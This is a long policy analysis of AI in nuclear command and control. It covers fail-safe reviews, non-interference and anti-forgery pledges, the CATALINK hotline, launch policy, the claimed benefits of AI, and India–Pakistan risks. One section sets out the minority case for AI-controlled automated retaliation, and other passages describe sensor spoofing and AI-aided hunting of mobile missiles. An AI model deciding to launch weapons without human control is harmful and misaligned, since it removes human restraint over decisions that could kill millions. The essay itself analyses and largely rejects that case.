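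A state could set separate limits for different conditions, as the Pentagon does for warheads in normal storage and in accidents. It could have one limit for an ordinary year, another for each day of a severe crisis and a third for a successful intrusion into its network. It would have to repeat the assessment as opponents developed new methods. The Pentagon has moved in this direction for its weapons. The Department of Defense's *DOD Reissues Nuclear Weapons Systems Surety Program Standards* announces closer integration of cybersecurity with other nuclear safety risks. The figures for an intrusion would still be guesses about an opponent's skill, which is a good reason for a wide margin. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which concerns AI risks in general, recommends conservative thresholds wherever reliable estimates are missing.

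### Secret inputs

No government will publish how often its warning system fails or how an intruder might deceive it, but a government can publish the maximum risk it will accept without revealing those details. The Department of Defense's *DoDM 3150.02* (2014) publicly states the maximum detonation probabilities for American warheads. Under the 1996 manual, analyses of unauthorised launch went only to people with a strict "need to know", including a group that reviewed each weapon's safety.

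This is a reasonable model for control within one country, although the review groups have no oversight powers and consist mainly of representatives of the armed forces and related agencies. Competitive pressure could also weaken the standard. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that arms-race reasoning has already displaced proper safety goals in AI governance and lowered the thresholds. A military that badly wanted a new system could choose optimistic inputs or persuade its government to relax the limit.

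A rival government would see the number but none of the evidence. Saltini and Pan reply, correctly, that detailed rules about software are also extremely hard to verify, but a false probability may be harder to expose than a broken rule. An officer who defected could reveal a secret automatic launch system, while two honest analysts could easily disagree about a probability by a factor of 100. Governments could narrow such disagreements by publishing their methods and the kinds of failure they count, and by having experts from both sides assess the same invented command system.

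## Safety reviews, crisis communication and non-interference pledges

Governments can make a mistaken launch less likely even if they cannot agree on a maximum risk or on which tasks to bar AI from. They can review their own forces for weaknesses, pledge not to interfere with each other's command systems, protect communications between their leaders and give those leaders more time to decide. Most of these ideas predate current concerns about AI.

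### Fail-safe reviews

Berghofer (2025), in *Guarding the unthinkable*, traces the nuclear use of "fail-safe" to a US Air Force memorandum of 1958. Bombers would take off on an alert but would not continue to their targets without a specific order, so a dead radio would prevent an attack instead of causing one. Later safeguards include coded locks on weapons, switches that physically prevent detonation, and a rule that no one person can launch or detonate a weapon alone. A fail-safe review is a state's own examination of whether such protections still work and what they miss. As NTI's *Advancing Nuclear Fail-Safe Reviews* points out, a state can do this without negotiating with anyone. (NTI is the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which has promoted the idea since 2020.)

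The United States is the only nuclear-armed state known to have carried out comprehensive reviews, and it has done two. Senator Sam Nunn, later a founder of NTI, pressed for the first, which ran from 1990 to 1992. Defense Secretary Dick Cheney chose Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador to the United Nations, to chair the independent committee. According to NTI's *핵무기 페일 세이프 및 위험감소 연방자문위원회 1992년 최종 보고서 요약* (2026), a Korean-language summary of the final report, five study groups supported the work, covering policy and requirements, weapon systems, nuclear command and control, control devices, and ways to destroy a weapon remotely.

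The committee had to consider both halves of the "always/never" standard. *Avoiding Nuclear War Through Nuclear Failsafe* (Andreasen, 2024) reports that the committee approved more than 50 steps. Very few are publicly known. The clearest example is from the late 1990s, when the Navy added coded control devices to the Trident missiles on its submarines.

Congress ordered the second review in the defence act for fiscal year 2022. The review covered the weapons, NC3 and the systems that warn of an attack and assess it, and ended in 2024. NTI says that Congress has received a briefing. Berghofer assumed in October 2025 that it had not, but NTI worked with Congress on the mandate and is probably better placed to know. The findings are secret, and Berghofer found no public statement from the Trump administration about acting on them.

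Some secrecy is unavoidable, since a list of weaknesses would help an attacker, but governments have differed in how much they disclose. The Pentagon released the 1992 report only with large parts removed. The Department of Defense (2014) kept an internal review of its nuclear forces classified but published a summary, which admitted "systemic problems across the nuclear enterprise". That review dealt with personnel, training and investment and was not a fail-safe review. The public can see little more than the title of the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of DoD's Ability to Maintain Command and Control of Nuclear Forces* (2025). A government could reasonably publish a summary like the 2014 one and add how many recommendations it had accepted and completed.

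France publishes even more about its procedures. Its defence code describes the *contrôle gouvernemental*, a set of rules that separates the people who secure the weapons from those who would carry out an order. The government reports to parliament on these rules and updated them in 2024 to address new threats to information systems. French officials tend to avoid the word "fail-safe" because they consider their arrangements specific to France. Britain has a group that appears to audit the vulnerability of its deterrent, but the group's work is almost entirely secret. Either country may be doing much of the work of a safety review under another name.

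The Chinese position is harder to establish. The European Leadership Network's *Global nuclear fail-safe* lists a workshop with Chinese non-governmental partners, but no official Chinese review. In China-US Focus, the Chinese researcher Zhu Junwei described fail-safe broadly, including theft, loss and transport accidents as well as launches based on false alarms or disinformation. Berghofer notes that "fail-safe" does not translate easily into Chinese or Russian and suggests that the P5 begin with a glossary. That would be a modest but realistic start, since the P5 have already published a joint glossary of nuclear terms.

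### What AI changes in a review

NTI's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, written by Isabelle Williams in September 2026, calls for a new generation of reviews that take AI into account. She argues that AI may undermine three assumptions that earlier reviews could make: that systems behave largely as their designers intended, that human judgement is central to decisions, and that engineers can test a technology adequately before using it.

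Her proposal would also give reviewers more to examine. An inspector can remove and test a coded lock because it is a separate piece of hardware, but AI may affect nuclear decisions through intelligence analysis, targeting or cyber operations. Reviewers would therefore have to trace what a president hears in a crisis back to the software that contributed to it, much as Shanahan proposed for generative AI.

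Choosing the reviewers would be harder too. NTI's *The Fail-Safe Review* had already called for independent reviewers and substantial advice from scientists and private companies. Williams now observes that the people who build advanced models generally don't understand nuclear operations, and many nuclear operators don't understand the models. A panel would need both groups, and the government would have to check that company staff were not assessing products their employer hoped to sell.

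The interval between reviews may be the biggest practical problem. The two American reviews ended 32 years apart, and each took about two years. A supplier can replace a model several times in two years. It would make more sense to hold full reviews occasionally and a shorter one whenever a nuclear user adds AI or accepts a major update.

A review costs little compared with a weapon programme, but it occupies scarce experts with security clearances and may lead to expensive repairs or embarrass those in charge. Its failures are hard to see. If reviewers miss a fault, the first sign could be an accident. If officials ignore the recommendations, a later review might find the same faults, but only if someone orders one. Outsiders would notice only occasional changes, such as the locks on Trident.

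### A pledge not to interfere with nuclear command

A safety review protects a state from its own mistakes and may make an intrusion harder, but it cannot stop an adversary from attempting one. To address this, Kahl proposes in his essays with Sisson that the United States and China add to the Biden–Xi commitment a promise not to use AI to interfere with each other's NC3.

This would clearly cover an AI agent that broke into a warning network and altered its data, or a program that forged or blocked launch orders. Spying is a harder case, because software that only mapped the network might not count as interference, but a defender who found it could hardly be sure that it had left nothing behind. Sun notes in the same publication that some satellite channels serve both nuclear and conventional forces. An AI-guided attack on such a channel during a conventional war could break the pledge even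 if the attacker was targeting only the conventional traffic.

Kahl also wants the two countries to define which disruptions count as intentional and which as accidental or unauthorised. Those definitions would have to come with the pledge or soon after it, because a state accused of interference would otherwise call the disruption an accident.

The victim of a breach would have to establish three things: that somebody had interfered, who it was, and that they had used AI. Suppose investigators are 80 percent sure that a failure was an attack, 70 percent sure of the culprit if it was, and 50 percent sure, given both, that the attacker used AI:

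0.8 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.28

With these invented figures, they would be only 28 percent confident that the other side had broken the pledge. If the pledge banned all interference, whatever the means, the last factor would disappear and their confidence would double to 56 percent.

That is a good argument for the older and broader proposal from NTI's dialogue between American and Russian experts, under which each country would stay out of the other's nuclear systems whatever technology it used. A blank radar screen would alarm a president just as much if human hackers had caused it. Kahl's version may still be easier to negotiate because it leaves more options open, and it complements a commitment the two governments have already made.

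In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately of signs of interference with their missile-warning systems if the interference could create a risk of nuclear war. A similar duty would suit a US–China pledge, because the affected country could ask about a failure without first proving who had caused it.

Either government could adopt the restraint alone by telling its forces not to conduct such operations or, as the American and Russian experts suggested, by requiring the same approval for them as for nuclear use. It would give up a military option that commanders might want badly in a war, and perhaps some intelligence. A breach might stay hidden for years, or it might first appear as an unexplained malfunction during a crisis, when officers would have the least time to investigate.

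### Protecting leaders' messages from forgery

Kahl makes a related proposal about official channels between the two countries. Neither side would use AI to simulate or manipulate the other's communications, and both would agree on ways to verify text and voices. A defence minister can no longer rely on recognising a caller's voice when he is told that an attack has begun, or that a missile was fired by mistake and he should hold back.

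Digital signatures would deal with part of this. The sender's device uses a secret key to add a code to each message, and the receiver's device checks the code with a matching key that can be public. If anyone changes a word in transit, the check fails. Since the receiver never holds the secret key, neither government could forge messages from the other. For phone calls, officials could agree on challenge questions or confirm the main points in signed text afterwards.

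A signature proves which device sent a message, but not that the right person was holding the device or that the message is true. Sun wants crisis channels to also include technical means of telling a genuine system failure from a deliberate hostile act. That would probably require a government to hand over sensor records or software logs, which could reveal how its systems work. Few governments would do so for a rival during a confrontation.

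Forgers may also avoid the official channel. A false video of a president announcing a strike could spread on social media and reach the other side's leaders through their own staff. Authentication would then help only if those leaders had learned to distrust anything unsigned and the real president could send a denial quickly.

A state can authenticate its own orders without outside help, as the United States does with the president's codes, but rivals need a shared procedure to authenticate messages between them. The equipment is cheap. The more serious drawbacks are a short delay and the chance of rejecting a real message because a leader has lost a key. Regular drills would reveal a lost key but would be less likely to reveal a stolen one, because forged messages would pass the check. Both sides therefore need a way to cancel keys and replace the encryption.

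### CATALINK

Leaders cannot exchange secure messages if the link between them has failed or never existed. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The CATALINK Brief* (2026) describes a proposed hotline for the leaders of all nuclear-armed states. The idea appeared in the Nautilus Institute's *Last Chance* (2020), a workshop report written with two other organisations, which called for "radical simplicity", meaning as few components as possible, so that fewer parts can break or hide a weakness.

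CATALINK would consist of a dedicated device called the Puck, an always-active mesh network, and the Broker, an interface between them. A leader would type a message on the Puck, and the Broker would route it through the network. Many stations would relay messages by several kinds of signal, so messages could be rerouted if a station were lost. The Institute for Security and Technology expects text messages to take minutes. Because the design relies on open-source technology, each government could inspect it for hidden access instead of trusting another country's equipment.

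The main argument for a new system is that today's hotlines connect only two countries each, while a modern crisis could involve several. Nine nuclear-armed states would need 36 separate links for every pair to have one:

9 × 8 ÷ 2 = 36

CATALINK would supplement the existing hotlines. The institute says in *About CATALINK* that leaders could use it before, during and after a conflict. It seems most useful at the beginning and the end. If each message took three minutes to arrive and two to read, translate and answer, a single question and reply would take ten minutes. That is more time than a president would have for a decision after a missile warning, but it is fast enough to explain a naval accident or arrange a ceasefire.

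A better link also does not guarantee an answer. Beijing did not answer when the Americans called during the 2023 balloon incident. Silence on any hotline could mean that the message failed to arrive, that the leader was dead or that nobody had permission to reply. An automatic receipt would at least rule out the first explanation.

The project is further along than most such ideas, though how far is unclear. The Institute for Security and Technology and the European Leadership Network have said that it has gone "beyond the conceptual stage" and is ready for nuclear-armed states to evaluate, but in February 2026 the institute was still calling it a blueprint. The Swiss and German foreign ministries, whose countries have no nuclear weapons of their own, have agreed to fund its development through 2027. A nuclear-armed state could test the design alone, but the link would be useful only if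 at least one rival joined. Routine test messages would reveal a broken connection but not an eavesdropper, and a government that suspected eavesdropping would probably stop using the system for anything sensitive.

### More time before a launch decision

The measures so far try to improve what leaders know in the minutes after a warning. A president could also remove the need to decide in those minutes by ordering nuclear forces to plan on retaliating only after nuclear explosions or other firm proof of attack. This would protect against false alarms from any source, including AI, old software and forged messages. It would also weaken the case for faster and more automatic warning systems. Williams worries that AI could shorten the time for a decision until people have to rely on AI to keep up. A leader who intends to wait is under less of that pressure.

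Some states would lose much more than others by waiting. The figures below are invented. They are for a hypothetical enemy first strike that destroys every unfired land-based missile but leaves 60 percent of the warheads on submarines and bombers intact.

| | Warheads left if it fires its land-based missiles on warning | Warheads left if it waits |
|---|---|---|
| State with 400 warheads on land-based missiles and 1,100 on submarines and bombers | 1,060 | 660 |
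| State with 270 on land-based missiles and 30 on submarines | 288 | 18 |

The first state loses more than a third of its response but could still devastate an attacker. The second loses nearly all of its own and would probably want mobile missiles or more submarines before it agreed to wait. If all nine nuclear-armed states answered an appeal to abandon launch on warning, some would therefore give up much more than others.

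Andreasen lists other fail-safe measures, including limits on the president's sole authority. Requiring a second official's consent would make an impulsive order less likely, but it would use up some of the time available to decide, so it works best together with a policy of waiting. He also mentions equipment to destroy missiles after a mistaken launch, which one of the 1992 study groups examined. Such equipment could give leaders most of a 30-minute flight to correct an error they now cannot reverse. But an enemy who learned the destruct signal could use it to stop a whole retaliatory attack, which gives military planners a strong reason to resist the equipment.

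A government can change its launch policy alone and at little expense, apart from any new forces it buys so that it can safely wait before launching. But outsiders cannot see whether the change is real. Military exercises might still rehearse a launch on warning, and a president could restore the old policy with a single order. A rival can more easily check physical steps, such as storing warheads apart from their missiles. In a crisis, however, each side would watch for signs that the other was putting warheads back on its missiles, and might hurry to finish first.

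## Weighing the case that AI could make nuclear forces safer

A leader who plans to wait for proof of an attack needs reliable information and forces that can still retaliate afterwards (a "second strike"). In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability*, Depp and Scharre (2024) argue that AI could help with both, by improving early warning and making a second strike harder to prevent. But they also say the United States should firmly reject any system that launches nuclear weapons by itself. Many people who see benefits in nuclear AI also oppose such systems. A small minority argues that automated retaliation would make nuclear war less likely.

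Most of the claimed benefits remain untested predictions, because nuclear uses of AI were still a low priority at the Pentagon when Scharre and Depp looked back at their article in June 2026. They saw "modest progress" towards agreement among nuclear-armed states on human control, mainly China's 2024 commitment.

### Interviews with 32 specialists

The broadest recent survey of the possible benefits comes from the Nuclear Threat Initiative. Shaw, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies*, interviewed 32 specialists, including Lin, Hruby, Hellman and Admiral Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They grouped the answers into three risks:

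- new weaknesses in nuclear forces, especially through attacks on the people who run them and on the information leaders receive;
- new routes to nuclear use, for example through conflict over commercial satellites or non-nuclear strikes on nuclear forces;
- easier proliferation and terrorism, for example if AI helped someone to enrich uranium in secret.

The three opportunities were more confidence in warnings of attack, stronger deterrence with less pressure to race for weapons, and better tools for arms control and nonproliferation.

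Shaw and colleagues describe their findings as a range of responses, not a consensus. They write that "several" or "multiple" interviewees held a view but seldom say how many, so readers cannot tell which opportunities had wide support. Two of the 32 interviewees were leaders of NTI, and another, the venture investor Ray Rothrock, helped fund the study. The study is more useful as a list of possibilities than as a measure of expert opinion.

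The study recommends that Congress create a national commission on nuclear security innovation, modelled on an earlier commission on AI, to examine technology, diplomacy and partnerships with companies. It also recommends incentives and new offices to bring commercial technology into nuclear security quickly. Shaw and colleagues want the American modernisation programme, which they expect to cost between $1.2 trillion and $1.7 trillion, to emphasise innovation instead of replacing Cold War systems with newer versions. Klare and Liang of the Arms Control Association recommended nearly the opposite for command systems, which they would replace without adding unnecessary functions. Congress could set up the commission without settling that dispute, but bringing commercial software into nuclear command quickly would be hard to reconcile with Klare and Liang's advice.

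### Better detection and fewer false alarms

Warning systems already raise alerts automatically. The argument for AI is that it could tell real attacks from harmless events more accurately than fixed thresholds do. Agahi cites machine-learning software that the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force in 2024. It uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether the object is likely to be a missile. Agahi also describes software that could compare the heat of a suspected launch with records of earlier launches, or look for odd readings that suggest a faulty sensor.

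Regular missile tests and satellite launches supply real data on rocket motors, so the usual objection that there have been no nuclear attacks to learn from is only partly convincing. But nobody has recorded a mass attack in which radars and satellites fail one after another. Shaw and colleagues accept that engineers would need synthetic data, which algorithms generate to imitate events that have never happened. One interviewee urged great care in producing and checking it. Klare and Liang's warning that software may learn meaningless signs from simulated attacks also applies to this data.

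Shaw and colleagues suggest a "multi-model rule", under which several distinct models vote on a warning. Depp and Scharre raise a similar possibility, two independent systems with different algorithms and training data. The benefit depends partly on how many votes an alarm needs. Suppose three models each miss 2 percent of real attacks, and their errors are independent. If all three must agree, the share of attacks they miss is:

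1 − 0.98³ ≈ 0.059

Under a unanimous rule, the models miss nearly three times the share of attacks that one model would miss. If two votes are enough, they miss only about 0.1 percent but let through more false alarms. Both figures hold only if the models fail independently, which is unlikely if they all learned from the same synthetic attacks.

An adversary may also deceive the software. Shaw and colleagues cite the RAND researcher Edward Geist, who expects that putting false data into a rival's systems will become easier than detecting it. In *Whither Skynet?*, O'Brien (2019) points out that an adversary has every incentive to flood intelligence sensors with misleading data before a crisis, and that the sensors and communications links are vulnerable once fighting starts. People also struggle in such conditions, but O'Brien doubts that a machine would do better.

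AI may also lack the political context needed to interpret a launch. Agahi warns against relying on AI-generated assessments without checking the intelligence behind them, and cites the strike on an elementary school in Minab during the 2026 war against Iran, which killed more than 150 people. Some of NTI's interviewees still hope that AI will reveal an adversary's intentions, partly by analysing whom its leaders talk to. But during the pandemic, AI would have had the same shortage of evidence as human analysts. One interviewee recalled that Russian nuclear decision-making was especially hard to understand then because Putin saw so few people.

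### More time for leaders

If software cut two minutes from the assessment of a missile warning, a president with less than ten minutes to decide would benefit noticeably. But AI might save more time before a crisis reaches that point. O'Brien, who opposes automated nuclear command, gives an example from 1962. American intelligence had photographs of a Soviet cargo ship, the *Aleksandrovsk*, loading at a naval base known to store nuclear warheads, and others of it unloading in Cuba just before the missile crisis. Analysts did not connect the photographs until January 1963, after the crisis had ended. Meanwhile, American commanders had been planning to bomb and invade the island.

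Software that connected those photographs in October might have given President Kennedy days to consider the danger. O'Brien thinks this kind of help would be invaluable in a crisis. The evidence would probably have made an invasion less attractive, although some advisers might have used it to argue for an immediate strike on the warheads.

Better information also has drawbacks. In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, Slovic and Lin (2026) warn that current AI could speed up escalation and overwhelm leaders with information. One of NTI's interviewees worried that polished briefings from language models might lead a president to assume that subordinates had already judged the contents carefully.

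The 2025 Normandy briefing acknowledged that an adversary's faster operations could also use up the time AI saves. Even if the adversary did not speed up, a military command could turn a faster assessment into a faster launch schedule. A government that wants its leaders to have the extra minutes would have to write that into its procedures and practise it.

Language models may be more helpful when there is no deadline. In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, published by the conservative Heritage Foundation, Peters (2026) urges the Pentagon to use them to understand how conflicts might escalate. Shaw and colleagues suggest AI could also help find settlements nobody had considered. In a peacetime exercise, staff can ask the same question many times and discard foolish answers, which is useful because Jensen and colleagues found that models often changed their recommendations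 from one run to the next.

### Communications and access to weapons

The argument for AI in communications is that if an attack destroys part of a network, software can reroute messages faster than an operator can. A president who expects orders to get through later has less reason to send them early. Shaw and colleagues also favor shifting from a few large, vulnerable military satellites to networks of many small ones, such as SpaceX's Starlink, and quickly launching replacements for any that an enemy destroys.

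Much of this improvement would come from having more satellites, not from AI. It would also make nuclear command more dependent on networks shared with civilians and conventional forces, so an attack on those networks could be misread as an attack on nuclear command. Rerouting software is probably worth having, but a government could use it without sending nuclear orders over a commercial network.

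AI could also tighten control over who can reach a weapon. Shaw and colleagues note that off-the-shelf acoustic sensors can detect breaking glass throughout a room and alert many people at once, whereas security systems of the 1990s relayed alarms by radio from a central station. Software that detects small changes could alert guards to problems they might miss. One interviewee proposed electronic tags that would let a state prove its warheads were inside a declared area without revealing exactly where. The proof would rely on cryptography and would not need AI.

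The same technologies create new ways to attack the people with access. Traditional screening tries to exclude staff who seem disloyal or open to blackmail. Shaw and colleagues argue that screening is no longer enough, because an adversary can use commercial data and AI to find many members of a nuclear force and send each one tailored threats or deceptions. Better locks would not stop these messages from reaching crew members' phones.

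Depp and Scharre also warn against putting nuclear weapons on drones that can return to base. Firing a missile is a decision to strike, but a government might send out an armed drone only as a signal and then have to rely on the drone's software and radio link. In 2017, a small US Army drone flew more than 600 miles from Arizona to Denver after its operators lost contact. They want people to keep direct physical control of nuclear weapons until someone decides to use them, so they would rule out nuclear weapons on recoverable uncrewed bombers and submarines.

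### Surer retaliation and the search for missiles

Better communications and protection could persuade a government that its forces would survive a first strike. It would then have less reason to fire on an uncertain warning, and its rival would have less hope of disarming it. This is the most important of the claimed benefits, because it would reduce the danger from every kind of false alarm.

But AI may also help the attacker. Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that a large lead in AI could let one nuclear power disarm another without suffering devastating retaliation. The Federation of American Scientists memo on risk assessment likewise lists the loss of an assured second strike among the hazards that could cancel the benefits of better detection.

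Mobile missiles survive mainly because an attacker's information about them quickly goes out of date. Suppose a launcher can travel at 40 kilometres an hour in any direction, and one warhead destroys any launcher within three kilometres. If the last sighting is 90 minutes old when the warheads land, the launcher could be anywhere within 60 kilometres of that spot. Covering the whole circle would take at least:

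(60 ÷ 3)² = 400 warheads

If AI analysed satellite images fast enough to reduce the delay to 30 minutes, about the flight time of a long-range missile, the radius would fall to 20 kilometres:

(20 ÷ 3)² ≈ 44 warheads

These figures are invented, and a launcher that had to stay on roads would be easier to hit. But they show why faster analysis can threaten a force even if the attacker gets no new weapons. An attacker that could redirect its missiles in flight would need even fewer missiles.

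A launcher's base can also be easier to find than its owner expects. Shaw and colleagues describe how Jeffrey Lewis, of the Middlebury Institute for International Studies, and his team found a probable assembly site for North Korean mobile launchers. They built a digital model of a hall from a 2013 propaganda video, then looked for matching window patterns in satellite photographs. The work took skilled people, but Shaw and colleagues expect that AI might automate parts of it. They conclude that secrecy no longer protects nuclear forces as well as it once did.

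Governments that own the missiles can respond with decoys and false signals. If Geist is right that deception will become easier than detection, deception may protect mobile missiles while also undermining warning systems. But a government that relied on decoys could never be certain that they had fooled its rival.

The vulnerability of submarines is harder to judge from public evidence, because a navy that learned to track them would have strong reason to keep that secret. A country might therefore fear for its submarines long before anyone could find them. Improving its own communications would do little to calm that fear, and might alarm its rival if the improvements came with better tools for finding missiles.

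### The minority case for automated retaliation

Some strategists would guarantee retaliation by giving the decision to a machine. Depp and Scharre, who reject the idea, use the Soviet Perimeter system to explain its appeal. Leaders who trusted Perimeter to retaliate after their deaths did not have to fire at the first warning. In theory, the system, though dangerous, gave them time to discover that an alarm was false.

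In *America Needs a “Dead Hand”*, Lowther and McGiffin (2019) feared instead that hypersonic missiles and hard-to-detect cruise missiles would leave an American president six minutes or less to respond. As they acknowledged, their proposed AI system went well beyond Perimeter, because it would itself choose among responses the president had approved in advance.

They also considered three alternatives: forces that could better survive a first strike, a policy of striking first when intelligence showed that an enemy was about to attack, and new missiles near an adversary's borders to put it under the same time pressure and push it towards arms control. They wrote that they cared less about which option the country chose than about whether it dealt with the loss of time. In *The Big and Urgent Task of Revitalizing Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications*, Lowther (2019) later explained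 that they had given their earlier article a provocative title to attract readers, and that the response was mostly critical.

An essay in War on the Rocks sets out the serious theory behind the proposal, a rationalist argument that an automatic response, if the enemy knows about it, leaves less doubt about the consequences of an attack and less reason to test a leader's nerve. This works only if the machine is reliable and the enemy understands exactly what will trigger it. But a government has good reason to keep those details secret, since an enemy who knew them could look for a way around them.

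O'Brien disputes the premise that leaders have less and less time to decide. He argues that a hypersonic glide vehicle is slower over a long distance than an ordinary intercontinental missile, so it may give leaders more warning, although its target is harder to predict. Missiles from submarines near the coast could leave very little time, but the United States has faced that danger for decades.

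O'Brien also questions whether AI could do the job. Lowther and McGiffin mentioned a program that mastered the board game Go through repeated play, but conceded that nobody can learn nuclear war that way. O'Brien adds that a Go player can always see where the pieces are, while a nuclear command system may lose sensors and receive false reports. He proposes making retaliation more certain with mobile command posts, spare communications, sealed orders aboard submarines and a presidential aircraft that can refuel in flight. These measures address the fear that an attack on Washington would prevent retaliation, and they leave the decision with people. Lowther and McGiffin's first alternative, more survivable forces, would do much the same.

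### Automated threats in a survey experiment

Lowther and McGiffin wanted automation to prevent an attack. In *Delegating Destruction*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) tested whether it could also help an aggressor. Their theory draws on the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to. Threats against a nuclear-armed country are normally hard to believe, because carrying them out would invite retaliation. A computer would not hesitate for that reason unless programmed to.

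British participants read about an imaginary Russian invasion of Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his troops. In one version, he keeps control of the launch. In the other, AI will launch automatically when Russian sensors detect a NATO attack. British and American intelligence confirm in this version that the system is on.

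| | Public, September 2023 | Members of Parliament, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 800, each reading one version | 117, each reading both |
| Perceived chance that Russia would carry out the threat | 12.3 percentage points higher with automation | About 39 percent in both versions |
| Support for defying the threat | 20 percent strongly opposed with automation, 10.9 percent without | About 9 points lower with automation |
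| Perceived chance of accidental nuclear use | More than 13 points higher with automation | No significant difference |

A second survey of about 1,060 members of the public, in February 2024, left out a sentence saying that a computer rather than Putin would make the final decision. People again found the automated threat more credible, but the change in their willingness to defy it was not statistically significant.

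Automation made the MPs less willing to defy a threat, even though they did not find the threat more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have been less certain of their estimates, or may have thought that backing down would be easier to justify to voters. The experiment did not establish which explanation was right, and 117 people is a small sample.

Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, describe the effects as "meaningful but modest". They point out that a real government would struggle to prove it had such a system, because it would not share the code and would have an incentive to bluff. The experiment removed most of that doubt by having Western intelligence confirm the story, so the effects might be smaller in practice.

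A more credible threat does not necessarily make the world safer. Suppose NATO would intervene 50 percent of the time against an ordinary threat and 41 percent against an automated one, a drop similar to the one among MPs. Suppose also that Putin would carry out his threat 5 percent of the time, but the machine would do so 95 percent of the time. The chance of nuclear use would be:

- ordinary threat: 0.50 × 0.05 = 0.025, or 2.5 percent;
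- automated threat: 0.41 × 0.95 ≈ 0.39, or 39 percent.

With these invented figures, automation makes NATO less likely to intervene but makes nuclear use about sixteen times more likely, without counting false alarms. The threat would have to cut the chance of intervention below 3 percent to avoid increasing the danger. The same reasoning applies to a defensive system such as the one Lowther and McGiffin described, which would have to deter almost every attack to make up for the loss of human restraint.

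Schwartz and Horowitz conclude that NATO countries should not automate nuclear launch, and they favour a binding international ban even though verifying it might be impossible. They also recommend stronger second-strike forces, so that fewer governments feel they need automation.

### Benefits under a launch ban and under stricter limits

Most supporters of AI in nuclear forces would give up very little under a ban on AI launch authority. Peters thinks the risks of reducing human involvement in launch decisions probably outweigh the benefits, and Depp and Scharre want AI in early warning but reject automated retaliation. Stricter proposals would exclude some of the uses these supporters favour. The comparison below uses two of them, IPPNW's call to keep AI out of nuclear command altogether and the moratorium on high-risk models that Saltini proposed in 2023.

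| Use of AI | Launch ban | Stricter limits |
|---|---|---|
| Telling missiles from harmless objects | Compatible | Unclear under IPPNW's text, which does not mention early warning; the moratorium might exclude unreliable models |
| Watching a rival's missiles for launch preparations | Compatible | Conflicts with the moratorium if the model is high-risk |
| Suggesting ways out of a crisis with a language model | Compatible | Conflicts with both if the model is part of nuclear command |
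| Rerouting messages and detecting hackers | Compatible | Conflicts with IPPNW's exclusion; the moratorium would allow lower-risk models |
| Guarding weapons and checking identities | Compatible | Unclear under IPPNW's text; the moratorium would allow lower-risk models |
| Retaliating automatically | Conflicts | Conflicts with both |

Excluding AI completely would do the most harm in communications, where AI could make retaliation more assured without being used to judge whether an attack has begun. The moratorium would allow this use while keeping language models away from a president in a crisis, where their benefits are least certain.

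## Fitting restrictions to India and Pakistan

Most of the proposals described so far suit rivals whose missiles need about half an hour to reach each other. India and Pakistan share a long border, part of it disputed. In SIPRI's volume of South Asian perspectives, *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (Topychkanov, 2020), the Sri Lankan researcher Malinda Meegoda puts ballistic missile flight times in the region at under ten minutes. Cruise missiles may leave even less time. One that flies at 0.9 kilometres a second, roughly the speed of India's BrahMos, would reach a target 100 kilometres beyond the border in:

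100 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 111 seconds

Nobody could brief a prime minister in that time, let alone check whether the software had made a mistake.

### Short distances, separate warheads and China

Neither country's declared arrangements require a nuclear decision that fast. India promises not to use nuclear weapons first and to answer a nuclear attack with massive retaliation, which it could order hours later. Pakistan refuses to rule out first use, because it also relies on nuclear weapons to deter a conventional attack by a larger neighbour. But Saima Aman Sial, of the Center for International Strategic Studies in Islamabad, writes in Topychkanov's volume that Pakistan stores its warheads apart from its missiles. Control of the warheads rests with the Strategic Plans Division, which serves the country's nuclear command authority, rather than with the forces that would fire the missiles.

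The short flight times therefore matter most before anyone considers a launch. A leader who fears losing weapons in the first minutes of a war may want to disperse them, join warheads to missiles or give local commanders more authority early in a crisis. A rule for South Asia should probably bar software from triggering any of those steps, because a pledge about the launch decision would not cover them. Storing warheads apart from missiles also delays a launch, but that delay is shrinking because submarines have to carry the two together. India already has such submarines, and Sial expects sea-based weapons to give Pakistan a "ready arsenal".

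Authority to use nuclear weapons also works differently in India than in the United States. *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (Saalman 2026) describes a 2003 Indian government statement under which only a Political Council, chaired by the prime minister, can authorise nuclear use. A second council, chaired by the national security adviser, gives advice and carries out the orders. The government has also approved alternative chains of command for retaliation. A drafter should ask whether software could ever determine that the council is dead and an alternative chain has taken over, much like the program the CNA researchers imagined.

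Radar cannot show whether a missile or aircraft is carrying nuclear or conventional weapons. During their February 2019 crisis, India and Pakistan both flew aircraft that can deliver either kind.

China also complicates restrictions between India and Pakistan. Manpreet Sethi, an Indian nuclear specialist, notes in *Southern Asia 26 Years After the Nuclear Tests Review* (Sethi, 2024) that Pakistan sees China as a benign supplier of nuclear and missile technology, while India sees it as a threat. The Toda Peace Institute describes relations among the three countries as two unequal rivalries rather than a true triangle. An Indian satellite or algorithm meant to track Chinese missiles could also track Pakistan's, so India could not easily accept the limits Pakistan wants without weakening itself against China.

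### Indian and Pakistani views in 2020

SIPRI's volume grew out of a workshop in Colombo on 25 and 26 February 2019. On the second day, Indian aircraft bombed a target inside Pakistan in retaliation for a suicide attack in Kashmir. The eight contributors came from India, Pakistan, Sri Lanka, Russia and the Netherlands. Most thought AI could affect nuclear stability in the region, but none endorsed the view that it could cause a nuclear war there in the foreseeable future.

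Indian diplomats were already familiar with the subject. In 1988, ten years before nuclear tests made India and Pakistan declared nuclear powers, an Indian minister told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that command systems "stand in danger of becoming increasingly automated".

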